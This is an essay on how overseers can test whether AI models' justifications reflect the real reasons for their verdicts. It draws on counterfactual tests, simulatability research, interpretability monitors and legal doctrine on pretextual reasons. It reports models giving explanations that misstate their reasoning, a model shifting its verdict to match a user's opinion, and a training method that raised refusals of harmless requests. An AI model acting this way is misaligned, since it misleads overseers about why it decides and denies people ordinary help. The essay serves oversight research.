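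Models are easier to test this way than the judges in the general's appeal, who each saw only one defendant. The same model can judge each version of a file without remembering the other.

The overseer still has to edit carefully, since a rude letter that leaves out the tenant's illness changes more than the tone. It also helps to run the original file twice, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that repeating a question can change the verdict, so a single changed verdict may be noise. An unchanged verdict can also mislead. If the landlord gave too little notice and the tenant is destitute, either fact alone may be enough to keep her in the home, so removing one will not change the verdict.

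### Swapping the letters

Suppose again that Model A follows hardship and Model B follows politeness, each 95% of the time, and that their lapses are independent. After a swap, Model A's verdict changes only if it departs from its rule on exactly one of the two files, which has probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Model B's rule now favours the other side, so its verdict changes if it follows the rule both times or neither time, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

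A changed verdict therefore multiplies the odds in favour of Model B by 0.905/0.095, or about 9.5, and an unchanged one multiplies the odds in favour of Model A by the same amount. If the overseer starts at even odds and $c$ of $n$ swaps change the verdict, the odds in favour of Model B are

$$\left(\frac{0.905}{0.095}\right)^{2c-n}.$$

One changed verdict makes the overseer 90.5% confident that Model B is in use. Two changed verdicts in two tests raise that confidence to 98.9%, and three in three raise it to 99.9%. Paragraphs from a separate writer would not have changed the odds.

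Reading ordinary verdicts is much slower, because the two rules conflict in only one in ten disputes. The swap makes every dispute informative, even if the overseer doesn't know which side would suffer more. An overseer who does know can learn more from each pair, because the verdict on the version where the rules conflict provides a factor of 19 by itself.

Real models are unlikely to follow one rule in every dispute. Suppose a third model goes by hardship in 90% of disputes and by the letters in the other 10%. Its verdict changes after a swap with probability 0.9 × 0.095 + 0.1 × 0.905, or about 0.18, compared with 0.095 for Model A. Three swaps would almost certainly be too few to show the difference. In a hundred swaps, the third model's verdict would change about 18 times and Model A's nine or ten times, which is enough of a difference to raise suspicion.

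### Predicting the verdict on a changed case

Swapping the letters works only if somebody already suspects that the letters affect the verdict. Simulatability is a broader test of how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's verdicts on other cases.

The recent version comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model judges a case and explains its verdict. A second model, the predictor, sees the case, the verdict and a slightly different case, and predicts what the first model will decide there. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then judges the changed case, and the researchers compare the predictor's accuracy under the two conditions:

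$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

Suppose a predictor is correct on 60% of changed eviction disputes without the explanations and 75% with them. The normalized gain is 0.15/0.40 = 0.375, so the explanations removed 37.5% of its errors. A rise from 90% to 95% is smaller but gives a gain of 0.5, because it removes half the errors. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse. When accuracy without the explanations is close to 100%, a few cases can change the gain substantially.

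Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases required a prediction from a short profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two recorded features. Every tested model's explanations helped the five predictor models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

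Inconsistent answers make a model harder to predict, but they account for less than half of the shortfall from perfect prediction where the researchers checked. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%, while predictions based on its explanations scored 35.6%.

The gain was lowest, at 6.0%, on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. In one, driving on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so it saved the women both times. Its stated principle fits only the first verdict. A single pair of answers could be chance, though Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. Across all the tasks,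 5% to 15% of each model's explanations were misleading enough that all five predictors got the changed case wrong.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher in normalized gain, which is evidence that self-explanations contain some information that an outside observer lacks. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason separately before answering, so it can't come only from access to hidden reasoning.

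The advantage is small, however. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with an outside model's, so most of the benefit came from text that another competent model could have written. For example, such text can remind a predictor which symptoms usually matter in heart disease without revealing anything specific to the model that made the diagnosis.

### Explanations that repeat the verdict

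Earlier simulatability tests often asked the observer to predict the verdict on the same case that the explanation was about. An explanation that ends "so the tenant should stay" makes that prediction trivial, even if it contains no reason. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They estimate that about 85% of human explanations in a dataset of commonsense questions, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI, gave the answer away.

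Their correction sorts the explanations by whether an observer can guess the verdict from the explanation alone, without seeing the case. Within each group, they subtract the observer's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. The final score gives both groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{LAS}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

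Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the verdict and raise accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other ten lower it from 60% to 50%. The plain average is a rise of 26 points. The adjusted score is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points.

The correction can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, explanations from one model let the observer predict 92.31% of its answers, compared with 90.11% for human explanations of human answers. The adjusted scores were −1.31 for the model and 14.73 for the humans. But equal weighting also means that if 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score, so a few odd cases among them can distort it.

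Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage, where an explanation gives away the answer, as a fault, since most good explanations mention their conclusion. But when they asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, leakage was the best predictor of a high rating. An overseer who rates explanations intuitively may be rewarding them for restating the verdict.

Predicting a changed case avoids the simplest kind of leakage, because the predictor knows the original verdict in both conditions. An explanation might still help just by making the predictor more inclined to repeat that verdict. Comparing it with outsiders' explanations partly controls for this, since those explanations defended the same answer.

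### Why the results conflict

An older benchmark, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), gave much less encouraging results. It uses yes-or-no scenarios on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring and requests for harmful help. GPT-4 had to predict the probability that the tested model would say yes in a new scenario. It first saw ten similar scenarios with the model's answers, either alone or with explanations, but saw no explanation for the new one.

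Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising chatbot behaviour in real conversations. An AI investigator edited the prompts to find the cause, and the researchers trained models to give the resulting explanations when asked why they had behaved that way. Other models then used the explanations to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour.

Two more tests produced different patterns. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had a predictor anticipate a model's answer to another question about the same Wikipedia passage. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used variations on general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the table, error in the ALMANACS row is the average KL divergence between predicted and actual probabilities, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

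| Source | Models explained | Task | Effect of the models' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | 18, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2 | Predictions from short profiles; car dilemmas | Normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5% |
| Mills and colleagues | Two, with 3 and 7 billion parameters | Yes-or-no scenarios on 12 topics | Error stayed at 0.10 for one model and rose from 0.08 to 0.10 for the other |
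| Karvonen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B | Surprising behaviour in open conversation | No benefit before training; afterwards, weak predictors improved and strong ones got worse |
| Hong and Roth, passages | Three, with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Questions about a passage | Reasoning before the answer added 18 to 24 points; explanations after it added 3 to 4 |
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B | Yes-or-no questions | Added 30 to 32 points for a weaker predictor and about 15 for a stronger one |

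GPT-4 could use explanations, so the failure in ALMANACS had another cause. Mills and colleagues checked this with an artificial model whose workings they knew. A rough description of those workings cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. The real models' own accounts evidently contained little that was as useful. But both real models were small and are now old, and the researchers deliberately kept the scenarios in which behaviour was hardest to predict.

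On the moral dilemmas in ALMANACS, explanations left one model's error at 0.12 and raised the other's from 0.08 to 0.11. Explanations helped slightly with posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. These results and the 6.0% gain on car dilemmas suggest that explanations of moral verdicts are less informative than explanations of, say, a diabetes prediction, where the gain was 42.8%.

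Mayne and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues probably disagree largely because they tested different kinds of case. A patient profile has perhaps a dozen features, and an explanation that names the important ones is likely to cover whichever feature changes. In an open conversation, the cause may be a single odd word. The trained models' explanations of specific causes were confident but often wrong. Strong predictors, which could already infer a good deal from the conversation, did worse when they relied on these explanations. An eviction file containing two letters seems more like an open conversation than a patient profile.

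The gain also depends on the observer's ability. In the general-knowledge test, the weaker predictor gained about twice as much as the stronger one. The weaker predictor could decline to guess, so some of its gain may have come from answering more often. A large gain for a weak predictor doesn't mean that a capable overseer would learn anything.

The passage test gives another reason for caution. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so most of its value came from information about the passage. Reasoning written before the answer was far more useful than a later explanation in this test, but it had no such advantage in the general-knowledge test.

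Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same records of how one of them behaved, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. The result makes a small advantage in ordinary explanations look fragile, but doesn't refute it, because the study used only two small models with special training.

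### Training a model to say what would change its verdict

Developers can reward explanations that help an observer predict a model's verdicts. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, began by adding cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The model reasons and answers with the cue present. A simulator reads the reasoning and predicts what the model would answer without the cue, and the researchers check the prediction by running the model on the question without it. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to admit the cue's influence. Training then makes reasoning that leads to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that leads to wrong ones less likely.

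In one of Hase and Potts's questions, a woman had eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning. The user asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added, "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion, and again answered no. The new explanation is more faithful, but the verdict is as sycophantic as before. Hase and Potts intended this, since their method rewards the model for admitting an influence and doesn't discourage the influence itself.

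Training improved detection of planted cues by about 35 points on a score that also penalises false alarms. On the sentence task from e-SNLI, the share of influenced answers that the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The gain was only about 2 points when another model wrote more varied changes to the questions. On everyday ethics and legal questions, that gain came from the answers, because a simulator that never saw the reasoning improved too. Cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect, remained hard to detect.

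Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change its response, using thousands of experiments on other conversations. They then tested it on Reddit moral dilemmas to which the user had added an opinion. Before training, it always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was correct and 9% of the cases where it was wrong. Another copy, trained to explain its behaviour in its own words, attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where removing the opinion would change the verdict and 82% of the cases where it would not. For this model, at least, answers to a narrow question about a possible cause distinguished these cases far better than open-ended explanations did.

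### Changing the verdicts to fit the reasons

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train a model to be consistent without deciding in advance which side should give way. In one context the model describes how it handles a type of request, such as requests for hate speech. In another it responds to an actual request of that type. A group of judge models scores how well the response fits the description, and training raises the score by changing one or both:

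$$L = \lambda L_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

The model learns to describe its existing behaviour when $\lambda = 0$ and to behave as it has described when $\lambda = 1$. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing only the explanations raised the normalized gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Changing only the behaviour cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Changing both gave a gain of 0.66 and a success rate of 3.5%.

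Model B could become consistent in the same two ways. It could keep its verdicts and rewrite 100 paragraphs to give the letters as the reason, or it could keep its paragraphs about hardship and change its verdicts in the ten disputes where the more polite side would suffer less. A consistency score would not distinguish the two, but rerunning the old files would, because only the second changes any verdicts.

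Whether changing the verdicts is a defect depends on what the overseer wants to know. Someone investigating last year's evictions needs a description of the model that decided them, and a model since retrained to match its stated reasons would give a misleading one. For future cases, a Model B that really decides by hardship is an improvement. A judge who changes a vote after failing to write a convincing opinion for it also brings the verdict into line with the reasons, and few people would call that cheating. The new verdicts can only be as good as the stated rule. If that rule is that rude tenants should lose their homes, the model could become perfectly consistent by evicting them.

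Behaviour training didn't make the explanations more informative either. Its normalized gain was −0.29, even though the judge models rated the responses as increasingly consistent with the stated rules. The rules had stayed vague, and an outside predictor interpreted them differently from the judges. Without safeguards, the method often drifted towards the single principle "be safe", which fits almost any response. Pres and colleagues countered this by making the model state what it would refuse and under what conditions, and by using judges with different ethical theories, because such judges should disagree about a vague rule. A rule to "decide evictions fairly" is also vague and would need the same safeguards.

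They also warn that the training may discourage good strategies that are hard to put into words. Oldfather had a similar worry about judges whose decisions rest on many facts and impressions. A model that must always act on a rule that can be stated will be easier to oversee, but it may decide some disputes less well.

### Reading reasons from internal activity

All of these methods depend on what the model writes or decides, but researchers can also try to read its reasons from its activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen word, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into a list of labelled features. In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted, with or without one of the tools,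 whether an edit would change the behaviour of Gemma 3 27B.

None of the tools helped. The AUC was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, the natural-language autoencoder lowered the AUC from 0.793 to 0.654. In one failure, Gemma had filled in "xqc", a video streamer's name it copied from an unrelated default setting in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

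The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but they stated the connection outright for only 3 of 479 real causes. Such a tool might report that Model B had registered a rude letter and was about to find for the landlord, without indicating whether the rudeness affected the verdict. The same kinds of tool have done better at exposing odd habits that researchers had trained into a model, perhaps because those habits show up as content that is out of place in the conversation.

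For the eviction disputes, swapping the letters is simpler and more reliable than using tools that examine the model's internal activity. Those tools are most useful when no clean edit exists, for instance when an overseer wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that turning internal activity into text was proving tractable and that Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools in production. His team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

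## How an overseer should use a justification

An overseer who has swapped the letters in enough files will know fairly well whether the letters' tone affects a model's verdicts. The model still attaches a paragraph about hardship to each verdict, and the overseer has to decide whether to treat it as an argument for the verdict or as testimony about how the model reached it.

An overseer can check the premises that support an argument's conclusion, regardless of who wrote the argument or whether anyone believed it. For example, if the premises are that the landlord gave ten days' notice and that the statute requires thirty, the overseer can check the first against the file and the second against the statute.

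The same paragraph can also be read as testimony about why the model found for the tenant, which the statute cannot confirm. People judge a witness by how they learned the facts and whether they would gain from lying. An overseer can similarly judge a model by how developers trained it and how it has done in tests. If it was trained on lawyers' paragraphs or for raters' approval, the overseer has little reason to believe its account. A good record in simulatability tests gives some reason to believe it, at least for similar cases.

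An overseer may mistakenly treat a justification's success in one role as success in the other. For example, an overseer who looks up the statute and finds that it does require thirty days has confirmed the argument, but may then trust the testimony as well.

### Whether a sound argument is enough

Slosser and Olsen (2025) argue in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* that what matters in a legal explanation is "the quality of the justificatory reasons, and only that". To critics who think AI cannot explain legal decisions because it has no motives to report, they reply that nobody can inspect a judge's motives either. They add that the law requires the institution's reasons rather than the official's. An official who has to defend a refused permit reconstructs the authority's grounds, and her private opinion of the applicant is irrelevant.

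For a single verdict this seems largely right. If the statute requires thirty days, the tenant is entitled to win, even if the model was only responding to her polite letter. But unfaithful reasons cause problems for later tenants. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026), a law article on whether people have a right to a human decision, calls faithfulness "explanatory alignment". Without it, people lose guidance. A tenant who reads that hardship decides evictions will collect evidence of hardship, which Model B will ignore. People also lose the assurance that similar cases will be treated alike, because somebody in equal hardship who wrote a ruder letter may lose.

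If one official in a housing authority favours polite people, the authority can say that she departed from its policy. But if the authority sends every file to Model B, favouring polite people is its policy in practice, whatever reasons it publishes.

Cox does not think this favours human judges, because good judges often lack explanatory alignment too. A judge may know all the facts and still be unsure what the law or morality requires. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that the landlord has the better reading of the law. Wrongly evicting the tenant would do 10 units of harm, and wrongly making the landlord wait would do 2. Finding for the landlord has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and finding for the tenant 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The judge sensibly finds for the tenant, but writes an opinion arguing that the tenant's reading is correct, without mentioning the comparison of harms that settled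 the case.

Cox concludes that the demand for aligned explanations is no reason to prefer people to machines. That seems right as a comparison between the two, but the overseer of a model still has to predict its next verdict. What the model left out also matters. If they heard about them, most people would accept the judge's comparison of harms but not Model B's preference for polite letters.

### Holding an agency to the grounds it gave

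American courts regularly review official reasons that they have no particular cause to trust. One line of cases began when the managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganise the company. They paid about $328,000 for stock that would have a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The Commission found no fraud, but it made them give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles courts had already set for trustees.

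The Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) found that courts had laid down no rule against managers trading during a reorganisation. The Commission then offered a better ground. It argued that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that its own long experience justified a strict rule against their trading. The Court accepted that the Commission might be able to adopt such a rule, but held that the order could not stand on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order.

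Courts are more lenient with one another. An appeal court affirms a correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, as happened to Hutcheson's colleagues with the dull opinions, because sending the case back would only produce the same decision. Stack (2007) points out that the Supreme Court also upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated. Courts don't do this for agencies, because Congress gave the choice to the agency, and a court that supplied its own reason would be making that choice itself.

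Under *Chenery*, the Court looks for the basis of the order in the Commission's own opinion, so it tests whether the stated grounds support the order but not whether they led to it. A careful drafter can therefore hide any motive by stating an adequate ground at the outset.

A decision-maker who gives poor reasons can try again with better ones. Justice Hugo Black predicted in his dissent that the Commission would simply change the form of its decision. In 1945 it again refused to let the managers profit, this time citing the statute and its own experience. Two years later the Supreme Court upheld the new order, noting that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". Justice Robert Jackson complained that this made judicial review "a hopeless formality". He also pointed out that the Court was deferring to the Commission's experience with a problem that, by the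 Court's own account, the Commission had never faced before.

The rule still has some value, because it stops lawyers from defending a decision with reasons nobody considered when making it. An overseer could likewise disregard any justification a developer produces only after somebody complains.

### A contrived reason

In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US commerce secretary, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau preferred to use existing government records and predicted that the question would lower response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%.

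In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census as an argument. The Census Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of 13.8 million people with the question and about 35 million without it. It was Ross's job to weigh that difference against a lower response rate, and the Court called his decision "reasonable and reasonably explained".

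The same explanation failed as evidence of why Ross acted. More than 12,000 pages of internal documents showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in them connected that early work with the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought his own task was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Act. After Ross contacted the attorney general himself, the Justice Department sent a request that drew heavily on drafting by Ross's staff, then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. The Court concluded that the only stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back to Ross's department, without holding that the question itself was unlawful.

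Like a separate writer, the policy director knew the verdict but not the actual reason for it. He found a justification good enough to satisfy the Court on its merits.

Several justices thought the Court should have stopped there. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the documents proved at most that Ross favoured the question before he settled on a rationale. He warned that opponents of almost any policy can allege a hidden motive. In a separate opinion, quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, Justice Samuel Alito denied that courts may ask whether Ross's reasons were "his real reasons". Murray (2020) argues in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* that the statute on agency procedure does not forbid pretextual explanations.

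The rule is narrower than these objections suggest. All the justices who discussed the point agreed that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. A drafter can therefore state a reason that played a small part and omit the main one. Discussing the search for a rationale in person instead of by email would also help the drafter, because it would leave less written evidence for a court to review.

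A model's closest equivalent to those 12,000 pages is a log of its instructions and drafts. The log would show an instruction to find the best argument for a given verdict, but not Model B's preference for polite letters, because nobody wrote that preference down.

### Comparing the jurors

Each side in an American criminal trial may remove a set number of prospective jurors, traditionally without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not use these strikes to discriminate by race. Once the defendant shows grounds for suspicion, the prosecutor has to give reasons unrelated to race. The trial judge must then decide whether those were the actual reasons or a pretext.

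Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, who is black, six times for the murder of four people. At the sixth trial, the prosecution struck Carolyn Wright, a black prospective juror. Its stated reasons included that she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court compared her with white prospective jurors. Three of them also knew many people involved in the case, but the prosecution asked them no individual questions about those connections. The prosecution had also claimed, apparently wrongly, that Wright had worked with one of Flowers's sisters.

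The Court also considered the wider pattern. Over the six trials, the prosecution had struck 41 of the 42 black candidates it could have struck. At the sixth, it asked five black candidates a total of 145 questions, but asked the 11 seated white jurors only 12. It used five of its six strikes on black candidates, although only six of the 26 people available were black. If it had drawn six names at random, the chance of striking at least five black candidates would have been about 1 in 1,900. Prosecutors do not strike at random, so this low probability rules out only luck. The Court relied on all the evidence together and declined to say whether any one part would have been enough.

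The comparison resembles a counterfactual test run on existing cases. If candidates were removed for knowing witnesses, white candidates who knew witnesses should have been at risk too. But no two people are alike, so a prosecutor can usually find some difference between them. The Court thought the lopsided questioning was an attempt to find such differences. Someone who answers 29 questions will supply more grounds for removal than someone who answers one. A more careful prosecutor would question everyone equally, then choose reasons that didn't apply to anyone the prosecutor wanted to keep.

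Each strike would then look acceptable on its own. Mississippi's supreme court had noticed this after the third trial, in which the prosecution had used all 15 of its strikes on black candidates. The court said that each strike might have seemed neutral, but that the judge had a duty to look at them as a whole. An overseer who reads Model B's paragraphs one at a time makes the same mistake as a judge who considers each strike separately.

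### Whether judges must be sincere

These rules govern officials and prosecutors, but scholars disagree about whether judges must believe the reasons they publish. David Shapiro argued in 1987 that every other limit on judicial power depends on candour, since a statute or precedent hardly constrains a judge who feels free to think one thing about it and write another. Scott Idleman answered in 1995 that candour is one value among several, and that a prudent judge may sometimes hold back, for instance to protect public confidence in the courts.

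Micah Schwartzman defended judicial sincerity in 2008 because it makes judges' reasons "available for public scrutiny" (quoted in Cox). Cox also cites Mathilde Cohen, who argues against requiring published reasons to match the real ones, and Paul Butler, who thinks judges should sometimes lie. Butler refers to Robert Cover's work on judges who opposed slavery but had to apply the laws that upheld it.

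A sincere judge can still give unfaithful reasons, because judges can be mistaken about why they voted as they did. Scott Altman suggested in 1990 that "perhaps judges should be candid but not introspective", which would leave such mistakes uncorrected. Sincerity is an even less useful standard for a model, because it is unclear whether a model believes anything. An overseer can at least test whether the model's stated reasons match the ones that led to its verdict.

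Idleman's argument for reticence also concerns what the public reads, so it gives a model no reason to withhold anything from its overseer. The overseer could receive a fuller account than the landlord and tenant do.

### Reasons that a litigant can contest

A tenant who loses may want to contest the verdict. European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI. The right under the EU's data protection law covers only fully automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice called it "a genuine right to an explanation" and said that its main purpose was to let people contest decisions. The EU's AI Act gives a broader right that extends to systems that assist judges. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that neither law settles whether the explanation must be faithful.

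The question already matters in practice. In a Brazilian system called INACIA, a language model first classifies cases by whether they have a basis in law, and only then, as instructed, gives reasons for the classification.

The best case for accepting plausible reasons rests on human dignity. On this view, a fair procedure treats litigants as rational people who can take part in the argument, so it must give them reasons they can answer. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more of AI than of humans is a double standard. A judge's upbringing and mood do not appear in the judgment, and litigants contest the reasons that do. Miao proposed that people should learn as much about an AI system's decision as they would about a human's. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that this doesn't permit anyone to invent an explanation.

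Metikoš and van Domselaar also acknowledge that unfaithful explanations can send litigants after factors that hardly mattered and make a bad system look respectable. For example, a profiling system could sort people by ethnicity while giving explanations that falsely describe it as unbiased. But requiring faithful explanations may mean using a simpler model, which is sometimes less accurate and often more expensive to build, and few litigants or lawyers could audit the model anyway. They lean towards a "relational" approach, which focuses on whether the procedure treats people as equals and whether those people can use the explanation in practice.

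The argument from dignity is persuasive only if winning the debate can change the result. Suppose Model B rules against a tenant on the stated ground that she has ample savings, and she produces a bank statement showing that she has none. A human judge who had relied on the savings would have to find another reason or change the verdict, but Model B would return the same verdict with a new justification. A debate that can't affect the decision about her home hardly shows respect for her. Plausible reasons can be enough to let someone contest a decision, provided that refuting them reopens it.

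### Whether AI can have the right kind of reasons

Some scholars think that no explanation from an AI judge could be adequate, even a faithful one. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines a creature that predicts judges' opinions word for word from statistical patterns in earlier texts. People appoint this "syntax monster" as a judge, and it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster's true answer is that certain patterns of characters tend to follow others. That explains the ruling but offers no justification for it. Afrouzi argues that any AI that works by correlation has the same defect, even if its opinions are identical to a good judge's.

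Afrouzi objects to the basis of the monster's decision, so the excellent legal reasons in its opinion do not answer the objection. Those reasons can still be used as an argument, and a human judge who checked them could adopt them. Afrouzi concludes that AI should not replace judges, which leaves room for that kind of help.

Even if a model runs on correlations, an overseer also needs to know which features of a case change its verdict. Models A and B may both be entirely statistical, but Model A's verdict changes when the tenant's hardship changes, and Model B's changes when her tone does. Afrouzi's argument counts equally against both, so it may be a reason to use neither as a judge, but it doesn't help an overseer who has to choose between them.

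Other scholars would use legal theory to improve how models decide. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo compares judging with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Judges work from past cases and general principles, and their reasons inform later judges who treat the case as precedent. Caputo likens training a model on written principles to Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret law in light of moral principle, and training it on decided cases to Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy.

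Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey legal alignment in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. One proposal is to have models comply with the content of the law. Another is to have them use lawyers' methods of interpretation when their instructions don't clearly cover a case, such as when a principle in a developer's constitution is ambiguous. They present legal alignment as a minimum standard that supplements other methods, and they doubt that current systems can yet make the complex moral judgments that some legal theories require.

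Methods of interpretation should improve a model's arguments, and they give an overseer a standard for checking them. These methods constrain the verdict less, because a model that has learned Llewellyn's opposing maxims can defend either result. Precedent looks more promising, because an overseer can compare a model's stated reasons in one case with its verdict in the next.

### Four policies

The easiest policy is to label the reasons with who or what wrote them. A useful label would also record whether the writer already had the verdict, what else the writer received, and whether the writer could send the case back. In the census case, a label on the Justice Department's letter would have shown that the department receiving the request had helped to write it. Labels have two main drawbacks. Readers may dismiss a good argument because a machine wrote it, and they may mistake "the model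 wrote its own reasons" for a guarantee that the reasons are faithful.

A stronger policy is to reopen the verdict whenever its justification fails. Drafting can then change the outcome, as it does when judges find that an opinion "won't write", and litigants have a reason to contest the stated reasons. But reopening takes time, and *Chenery* shows that the second round may produce only better prose. That risk is acute with a model, which can produce new drafts with almost no effort. Suppose a reviewer rejects a bad justification nine times in ten. If the model may submit ten independent drafts for the same verdict, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The overseer should therefore have the case decided afresh, without showing the model its earlier verdict, and limit the number of attempts. Where the law plainly allows only one result, the overseer can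 correct the reasons without reopening the verdict, as appeal courts do.

An overseer can also hold the model to its stated grounds in later cases. Model B might cite the terms of the lease in the ten disputes where hardship would not support its verdict. Each justification is reasonable by itself, but an overseer who keeps a register of the stated grounds can ask the same question that was asked about Carolyn Wright: if the lease outweighed hardship in these ten disputes, why did it not do so in similar ones among the other 90? The model must then state a rule for when the lease prevails, and the overseer can apply that rule to the next file. Once the model is held to its stated ground in this way, it matters less whether that ground was faithful when the model first gave it.

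This policy rewards vagueness, because a model that always decides "in all the circumstances" never contradicts itself. The policy can also entrench an early mistake, so the model needs some way to depart openly from an earlier ground, as courts do when they overrule a precedent. Some problems are also too varied for a general rule to capture, which is partly why the Supreme Court let the Commission proceed case by case in 1947. Cox raises the related question of whether to settle moral uncertainty once for a whole class of cases or separately in each. A rule fixed in advance suits self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate, but courts exist partly to work through the hard cases.

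The last policy is to audit the verdicts without reading the justifications. An auditor who never reads them cannot fall for a persuasive one, and the figure of 41 strikes out of 42 looked alarming without any explanation from the prosecutors. But an auditor who only counted verdicts would wrongly conclude that Model A favours politeness. The politer side wins 90 of the 100 disputes under Model A too, because it usually happens to be the side that would suffer more. Swapping the letters avoids this error.

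An audit of verdicts also doesn't show whether the model has misread the statute, and it finds only the influences that somebody thought to test. The model's justifications are useful here because they give an overseer things to check.
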